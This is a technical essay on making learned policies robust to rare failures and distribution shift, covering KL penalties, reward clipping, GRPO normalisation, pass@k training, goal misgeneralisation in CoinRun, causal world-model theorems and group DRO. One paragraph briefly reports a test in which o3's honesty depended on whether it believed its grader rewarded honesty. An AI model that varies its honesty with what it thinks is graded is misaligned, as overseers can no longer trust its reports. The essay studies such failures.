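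The two analyses disagree about what a policy's score guarantees. The entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform reference only by a constant, so both produce the same policy, but the constant changes the guarantee. In the two-action example, the entropy version of the score is 1.313, which is more than any policy can earn under the original rewards, so it can't be a guaranteed minimum for them. Brekelmans and colleagues argue that this is why Eysenbach and Levine's plots seem to show policies that aren't robust even to their own training reward. The KL version's guarantee covers the original rewards, and a stronger penalty protects against larger changes to them.

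*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves the converse, that an entropy bonus can solve any problem of robustness to a set of rewards, given the right training reward. But the reward in the proof is the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so computing that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

For language models, the KL penalty gives limited protection against errors in the reward model. It guards against an adversary that can alter only the rewards, and training applies it only to the prompts used, so the protection doesn't necessarily extend to new kinds of input. The penalty also doesn't make a policy averse to gambles, because the spread of an action's rewards still has no effect of its own.

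Staying close to a reference policy is also only as safe as that policy. In the database example, suppose 2% of backups are corrupt and the reference policy skips the check on 90% of jobs. Fast, which skips the check, then averages −0.02, and steady averages 0.4. With $\tau = 1$, the best penalised policy still skips the check on about 86% of jobs.

### Random actions during training

Reinforcement learning needs some randomness, because a system that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. This randomness produces caution only if the algorithm accounts for it when valuing actions.

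A standard textbook example uses a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. The agent starts at one end of the cliff and has to reach the other. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns the agent to the start. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time.

Two algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, learn different routes. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move it towards the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next:

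$$\text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one, so it learns the shortest route, right along the edge. SARSA includes the random actions in its estimates and learns a longer route away from the edge. During training SARSA earns more, because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off.

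SARSA's detour earns more reward on average while the agent sometimes acts at random. With four directions to choose from, a random action leads off the cliff on about 2.5% of steps along the edge, so each of those steps carries an expected penalty of 2.5. Moving one row away adds just two steps to the whole trip. But SARSA is still maximising an average, and the risk it avoids comes from its own random actions. If the agent gradually stops acting at random, both algorithms settle on the path along the edge.

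Policy-gradient training of language models resembles SARSA in this respect, because it scores answers that the model samples from its own probabilities. It therefore favours avoiding positions where one unlucky word ruins the answer, if the reward reflects the damage. The strength of this effect depends on how random the sampling is during training, which may differ from how random it is in deployment.

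Q-learning can also favour uncertain options because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, even if each is right on average. In another textbook example, an agent can move right and finish with a reward of 0, or move left to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Early in training, Q-learning goes left much more often than right, because at least one of the actions there has usually had a lucky result. Later it goes left less often, but still too often. Double Q-learning removes this upward bias by using one set of samples to choose an action and another to value it.

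### The shape and scale of the reward

Developers can make a policy risk-averse by training it on a concave function of the result. With the square root, for example, a sure result of 0.4 scores 0.63, while a coin flip between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 on average, even though the flip has the higher average result. A logarithm makes the policy even more risk-averse, because a result of zero scores negative infinity.

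A guaranteed reward for giving up has a similar effect on behaviour. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes language-model training with a fallback reward of 0.4. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and falling back always earns 0.4, a policy maximises its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above 40%. This can look like caution, but the policy is still risk-neutral.

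Pass/fail grading gives a bad result the same score as a terrible one. Suppose a test for the database system records only whether each job finished correctly and on time. The fast policy fails when the backup is corrupt, and the steady policy fails when its check takes too long, say on 3% of jobs. Training then favours the fast policy as long as fewer than 3% of backups are corrupt, even though its failures lose databases while the steady policy's only cause delays.

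Reward clipping replaces any reward beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate the updates. If the limits are −1 and 1, losing a database counts as −1 instead of −50. With clipping, fast averages $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the share of corrupt backups. It therefore beats steady's 0.4 until $p$ reaches 30%, compared with 1.18% under the original rewards.

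Normalisation can hide severity even more thoroughly. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the standard form that *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) sets out, the training signal for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group, $\operatorname{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

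Suppose a group contains eight attempts at the same database job, four fast and four steady. If the backup is sound, the rewards are 1 for fast and 0.4 for steady, which normalise to +1 and −1. If it is corrupt, the rewards are −50 and 0.4, which normalise to −1 and +1. Normalising gives the disaster the same weight as a small delay. If the policy can't tell in advance which backups are corrupt, training favours skipping the check as long as fewer than half of them are. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the threshold of 1.18%. Some researchers leave out the division, including Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who note in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that dividing introduces bias.

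Normalisation also changes how much weight training gives each problem when answers are marked only right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that the simplest policy-gradient method maximises the average success rate $t$, while GRPO maximises something close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{t}$. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so a small improvement on a problem the model solves 99% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. This helps remove occasional errors, but only when they turn up in the sample. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers, and a group in which every answer is right provides no signal.

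### Scoring several attempts

Developers often let a model try a problem several times. Best-of-$k$ scoring, also known as pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while all-of-$k$ scoring requires every attempt to succeed. If a policy solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the two scores are

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1-p(x))^k\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)^k\big].$$

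Suppose one policy solves every problem half the time, and another always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest.

| Policy | One attempt | Best of four | All of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem half the time | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Always solves 60% of problems | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The erratic policy scores much higher under best-of-four scoring. Failed attempts don't lower the score as long as one succeeds, so a policy can do well by trying varied and unlikely approaches. This suits mathematics or code when a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones, but not a system whose attempts have lasting effects. If the first attempt deletes a database, a successful second attempt won't restore it.

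The gap between these scores is large in current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% all 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved the largest share all 20 times, at 47.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second on that measure, with 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have solved almost none of them all 20 times, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks that it does reliably. We can't tell from these scores what in each company's training caused the differences.

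Several research groups have trained language models on best-of-$k$ directly. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, begin with an example much like the cliff. A policy picks a number, with some random error, and the reward is the number's square up to 1 and zero beyond. The best policy aims closer to 1 as $k$ grows, because more of its tries can overshoot as long as one lands just below 1. Walder and Karkhanis describe such policies as more risk tolerant.

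They then trained Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, sampling 16 answers to each problem. The table compares training on single attempts with training on best-of-eight. Each cell gives accuracy on one attempt, then on the best of 16.

| Model and task | Trained on one attempt | Trained on best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2%, 42.6% | 20.7%, 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4%, 72.8% | 63.6%, 79.3% |
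| Gemma 2 9B, easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0%, 8.2% | 26.7%, 44.5% |

In mathematics and coding, the model's best-of-16 score rose and its single-attempt score fell slightly. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, best-of-eight training improved both scores, probably because it encouraged the model to explore. Walder and Karkhanis also got most of the benefit without lowering the single-attempt score by training on best-of-eight for 1,500 steps and then switching to single attempts. A risk-seeking stage early in training therefore need not make the final policy less reliable.

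Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the drop in single-attempt accuracy to conflicts between problems that share parameters. Raising the chance of solving any one problem raises both its single-attempt and best-of-$k$ scores, but an update that helps on one problem can hurt on others. Best-of-$k$ training multiplies each problem's gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. For $k = 4$, this is 2.9 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one that it solves 90% of the time. Suppose an update raises the success rate by one percentage point on one of these hard problems and lowers it by one point on each of three easy ones. Average single-attempt accuracy across the four problems falls by half a point, while the best-of-four score rises by about 0.7 points and the all-of-four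 score falls by more than 2 points.

Jiang and colleagues use a formula that covers both attitudes to risk. For each prompt, they maximise

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

which approaches the average reward as $\beta$ approaches 0, the highest possible reward as $\beta$ grows, and the lowest as $\beta$ becomes very negative. With $\beta = 4$, the policy that solves every problem half the time scores 0.83, compared with 0.6 for the one that always solves 60%. With $\beta = -4$, it scores 0.17 and the other still scores 0.6.

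They chose positive values of $\beta$ because pretrained models start with a strong preference for a few kinds of solution, and ordinary training can get stuck on those. In a test with 100 possible actions, they started a policy near an action worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with $\beta$ of 4 or more found the best action. On six mathematics benchmarks and five language models, the risk-seeking version of GRPO improved best-of-$k$ results while matching or improving single-attempt accuracy.

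Ordinary training seems to narrow a model's range of solutions more on some tasks than on others. Jiang and colleagues cite a growing body of evidence that it raises single-attempt accuracy while best-of-$k$ stagnates or falls below that of the original model. But *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models trained on tasks with many steps consistently beat their original versions on best-of-$k$, with three different algorithms. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reliable without narrowing its range of solutions.

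### Flat minima

All these effects come from choices about rewards or sampling. Gradient descent may itself also be biased towards flat minima, which are parameter settings where the loss is low and small changes to the parameters barely raise it. At a sharp minimum, the same changes raise the loss steeply.

Part of the reason is that training with large steps can't settle in very sharp minima. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. The noise from random batches also drives training away from sharp minima, since it raises the loss more where the loss is steep.

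Sharpness-aware minimisation turns this tendency into an objective. It looks for parameters $\theta$ with

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \delta),$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\rho$ is the size of the largest change to the parameters that it considers. In practice, the algorithm takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This is a worst case over parameters, but $L$ is still an average over situations.

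Flatness may help a network handle unfamiliar inputs. A network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, so making a weight 1% larger has the same effect as making the input it multiplies 1% larger. A network that tolerates small changes to these weights must therefore tolerate some small changes to its inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation has improved test accuracy for many image classifiers, and in some experiments it has made them slightly more robust to inputs designed to cause errors.

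But flatness depends partly on which weights a network uses to compute its function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should output the input unchanged. Any pair with $ab = 1$ does this. With a squared-error loss of $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the total curvature at such a pair is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 when both are 1 and about 100 when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so the difference in sharpness can't make one more robust than the other. Experimental results are also mixed. Sharpness is often a poor guide to how well modern networks generalise, and in some comparisons of fine-tuned models the sharper ones did better on shifted data.

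A network can sit in a very flat minimum and still fail badly in cases that are rare in the training data or missing from it, because the curvature of the average loss weights situations by their frequency, as the gradient does.

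## What happens when deployment differs from training?

The best policy for the training distribution can still be the wrong one to deploy. In the database example, fast is the correct choice in training, where 1% of backups are corrupt, because it has the better average. If the share rises to 2% after release, steady has the better average.

Distribution shift also causes trouble because many policies can have the same average score in training and differ only in situations that training left out. The policy that training produces then depends on the learner's inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

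### Policies that tie in training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. At first, each infected person infects about $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average, so cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Early data are enough to estimate this rate, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A growth rate of 0.25 per day fits $\beta = 1.25$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 20$ equally well, but the first pair implies that about 2% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second about 53%. The forecast depends on the value of $D$ at which the fitting algorithm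 starts.

The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier already trained on a much larger set of images. They tested all the copies on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies (in percentage points) in brackets.

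| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

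Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 copies' accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies. Most of the failure was common to all 50 copies, so it must come from something they share, such as the architecture or the training data.

Medical and language models showed similar differences. Ten versions of a classifier for eye disease, again differing only in their random starting point, gave similar results on images from the four types of camera used in training. On images from a fifth type, two of them gave clearly different probabilities. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Their judgements all correlated closely with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions differed in how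 strongly they linked professions with gender, and the correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

When several models are equally accurate on average, a developer can test them under shifted conditions and keep the one that does best, so robustness may not reduce average accuracy. In other cases, robustness and average accuracy conflict. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model for those data would use it. A developer who wants a model that works on unmarked skin has to accept a lower score on the original test.

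### The wrong goal in CoinRun

In unfamiliar situations, a policy may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The paper's best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

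During training, the computer-generated levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right".

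Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help an agent distinguish the intended goal from another that fits those levels equally well. *CoinRun* (2023) reports goal misgeneralisation in an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

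Such a small amount of variation can work because going for the coin is at least as good as always running right on all the other levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of its average reward when 2% of the coins are elsewhere, but it gains nothing on the other levels to offset that loss. Average-score training can therefore easily remove a rare failure if the failure appears in training and fixing it doesn't lower the score elsewhere. The developer first has to think of varying the coin's position, unless an algorithm searches for levels on which the agent's regret is large.

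But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. They then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

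It's also hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. The CoinRun agent also had a critic, a component that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The same rewards had apparently trained the policy to go right and the critic to assign high values near the wall.

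A competent policy with the wrong goal can pose a worse tail risk than an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues point out that it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent policy can only cause accidents. The agent in the CoinRun experiment only missed a coin, and we can't tell from that experiment how often more capable systems would fail like this, or how badly.

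### How much robustness a better average buys

Despite these failures, average performance in training is often closely related to performance elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared each model's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on a shifted one. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, with the scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

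| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like the CIFAR-10 originals | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| New photographs collected like the ImageNet originals | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models were usually less accurate after the shift, but those that were more accurate before it stayed ahead. Changing a model's size, training length or amount of data mostly moved its accuracy before and after the shift along the same line. The satellite result is especially relevant to worst-case robustness because its shifted score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. Models selected for average accuracy also did better in their worst region.

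This is compatible with the results on random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose ordinary accuracies were too similar to show a trend. The trend is clear between their two kinds of model. BiT was 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet, although its extra training data probably contributed to both gains. A better average is thus a good reason to expect better performance under many shifts, but it doesn't help us choose between two models with the same average.

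Because of this trend, a developer can easily mistake a generally better model for a specially robust one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) recommends crediting a method with improving robustness only if the model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. By that standard, most techniques meant to improve robustness did little for natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial ones. Training on more diverse data was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts.

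The relationship also does not hold for some shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a new hospital that stained and photographed tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accuracy on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and artificially altering the training images only reduced it.

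The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy after a shift can even become negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data and many irrelevant features can together be enough to cause this. A model can fit wrong labels by relying on the irrelevant features, which may do little harm on familiar data but a lot once the shift changes those features. The model with the best average score on familiar data can then be one of the worst in deployment.

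Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards. Large language models learn from far more varied data, which should help with many shifts, since varied data helped the classifiers. But their reinforcement learning covers a narrower range of tasks, so different policies can still earn the same score in that training. In the promise-breaking test by Højmark and colleagues, o3's behaviour depended on whether it believed its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. An average score under one belief would be a poor guide to behaviour under the other.

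### What robustness to every shift would require

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under every shift in some large set must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, so the agent can use it to predict what happens when an outside intervention changes one of them.

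The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are fixing a variable at one value or moving an object in an image by a set distance. The set $\Sigma$ contains all such interventions and all random mixtures of them. For every shift $\sigma$ in this set, the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ must come within $\delta$ of the best policy $\pi^*_\sigma$ in expected utility:

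$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma.$$

This is a limit on the agent's largest regret over an uncertainty set, as in minimax regret.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent labels patients as ill or healthy and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. We want to know what share $x$ of patients are ill, but we can only observe the agent's choices.

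1. Consider a shift that makes each patient ill with probability $m$ and otherwise leaves them as they were. The chance of illness becomes $m + (1-m)x$.
2. The best label is "ill" when this chance exceeds one half. If an optimal agent switches from "healthy" to "ill" at $m = 0.375$, then $0.375 + 0.625x = 0.5$, so $x$ is 20%.
3. Now vaccinate all the patients whom the first intervention doesn't make ill. If the switch moves to about $m = 0.444$, the rate of illness among vaccinated patients is 10%. Because the shift imposed the vaccination, the difference from 20% is an effect of vaccination and not just a correlation.
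4. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch when the chance of illness is anywhere between 45% and 55%. A switch at $m = 0.375$ then tells us only that $x$ is between 12% and 28%.

In general, the error in the recovered model is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model can be used to find low-regret policies under these shifts.

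The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This covers diagnosis and other prediction tasks, but not agents that act on their environment over many steps. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents. The theorem also requires that at least one shift changes which policy is best, and the proof excludes a few finely tuned environments. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

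The theorem makes a demanding assumption, low regret under every shift, and training on an average score doesn't ensure this. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean that training with a simple reward is enough to produce one. The training data may not contain the necessary information. Suppose a dataset shows only that a symptom and a disease tend to occur together. The disease could cause the symptom, or the symptom could cause the disease. Models based on either assumption would score equally well in training, but a drug that suppresses the symptom would lower the chance of disease only if the symptom causes the disease. The theorem therefore describes what selection for robustness to all these shifts would have to find, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training finds it.

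A sequel considers new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can pursue many goals, each consisting of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent sees the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, can get from any state to any other, and follows rules that never change. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

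$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is again to find where the agent switches, this time between betting that a transition will happen at most $k$ times in a series of attempts and betting that it will happen more often. The argument does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because they can be optimal without such knowledge.

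Under the formula, an agent may know little about rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the error for a transition with 50% probability is at most 7.5 percentage points. For a transition with 1% probability, the limit is 1.5 points, so the estimate could be zero. Reducing that limit to 0.1 points would require goals with about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues therefore note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn about some low-probability transitions.

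An agent also needs less knowledge to be competent at many goals than to be robust to changes in its environment. It can plan perfectly using one environment's transition probabilities without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it would need to know this if something altered one of them. So an agent that handles a wide variety of tasks in its training environment could still fail when the environment changes.

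Both theorems assume a worst-case limit on regret, while developers usually measure averages. Richens and colleagues tested the average case in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals but had low average regret, and a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results of this kind for average regret. These results also cover randomised policies and, with some changes, agents that see only part of their environment's state.

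However, an agent with a nearly perfect average can still choose wrongly every time in a rare situation. Nayebi's agents bet on whether some event will follow a series of actions, and their regret is the proportion by which they fall short of the best possible chance of winning. If an event has a probability of 90%, always betting against it gives a regret of $1 - 0.1/0.9$, or 89%. But if such bets make up only one in 1,000 of the tests and the agent bets perfectly on the rest, its average regret is below 0.1%.

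## Can training target the worst case directly?

Developers can make rare failures count for more than their frequency by changing the training objective. Worst-case training replaces the single training distribution with an uncertainty set and improves the policy on whichever member it currently handles worst. The set can contain mixtures of known groups, reweighted outcomes, different rules for the environment or different reward functions.

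### Training on the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies this idea to distributions of training examples. If the uncertainty set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model may lose accuracy because it is trained for distributions that will never occur. Group DRO uses a smaller set. The developer divides the training data into groups, and the set contains all mixtures of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective is that group's loss.

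Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is a good but unreliable clue. Of the 4,795 training photographs, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

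Their algorithm adds little to ordinary training:

1. Give each of the four combinations of bird and background a weight.
2. Draw a training example and multiply its group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a step size. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to its group's weight.

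Groups on which the network performs badly therefore get more weight in training until it improves on them. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training under different amounts of regularisation, a term for anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. One form was a penalty on large parameters, 10,000 times stronger than usual. Another was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table shows accuracy on new photographs.

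| Regularisation | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard regularisation, ordinary training and group DRO both classified every training photograph correctly. Group DRO still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but in a similar test with celebrity faces both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong regularisation penalty, the network can't fit every training photograph, so which ones it gets wrong depends on the objective. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the rare group fell to 35.7% even on the training photographs. Group DRO kept every group at 97.5% or better in training, and this mostly carried over to new photographs.

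After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training. It gained almost 28 percentage points on the worst group and lost 3.5 on average. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, it gained 11 points on the worst group and lost 1.4 on average.

A simpler method is to give every group the same fixed weight. This did nearly as well on Waterbirds, with 88.0% on the worst group, but on the sentence task it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the worst-case optimum that group DRO seeks is also an average-case optimum for some choice of fixed weights. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and they give a counterexample to show that such weights may then not exist. In it, one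 setting of the parameters has a loss of at most 0.6 on each of two data points. Whatever the weights, though, the weighted average loss is lowest at a different setting, which favours one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

### Why a perfect fit cancels the weights

If a network has zero loss on every training example, then its average loss, its worst-group loss and any weighted average of its losses are also zero. The network already minimises all of these objectives, so further training on a different one would not change it.

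Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some important cases reweighting doesn't lead training to a better one. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Their result covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as in group DRO, provided the weights eventually settle down and none shrinks to zero.

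The simplest case is a linear model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that start at 0, and one training example that the model fits when $a + b = 1$. Each step changes both parameters by the same amount, so training ends at $a = b = 0.5$. If we multiply the example's weight by ten, training reaches the same values faster.

With more examples, each step adds some combination of the input vectors to the parameters. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the examples when added to the starting parameters. Weighting the examples differently therefore changes the steps training takes but not the final parameters. Zhai and colleagues checked this with five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1. Ordinary training, equal group weights and group DRO all converged on the same parameters.

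The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For classification with the usual logistic loss, a linear model's parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, however the training examples are weighted. Weak regularisation doesn't help either. If a regularised network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs are within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from ordinary training. Reweighting can make a real difference only if the developer accepts a worse fit to the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

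The proofs assume a linear or very wide model and a very long training run. Early stopping avoids the long training run, and it worked on Waterbirds. But Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which these methods rarely beat ordinary training even with early stopping. The argument also applies less strongly to language models in pretraining. They can't predict every next word perfectly, so their loss stays well above zero, and improving predictions for one kind of text can worsen them for another.

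Zhai and colleagues point to several more promising approaches in later work. One is to collect more varied data or start from a better pretrained network, which changes the final model as well as the steps training takes to reach it. This agrees with the evidence on natural shifts in images, where only more diverse training data reliably helped. Another is to require a wider margin for smaller groups, so that the classifier must separate them more clearly. A third replaces the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as the model grows confident. For linear classifiers, this makes the final result depend on the weights given to training examples.

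### Training on the worst share of outcomes

Unlike group DRO, CVaR training doesn't need groups to be named in advance, because the worst reweighting in its uncertainty set always puts all its weight on the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. In supervised learning, the algorithm can therefore sort each batch by loss and train only on the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. However, the interpolation argument also applies to CVaR training.

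In reinforcement learning, luck can make the same action succeed or fail, so bad outcomes may remain however well the network fits its data. The gradient for a policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Z \le v\}\,(Z - v)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\Big],$$

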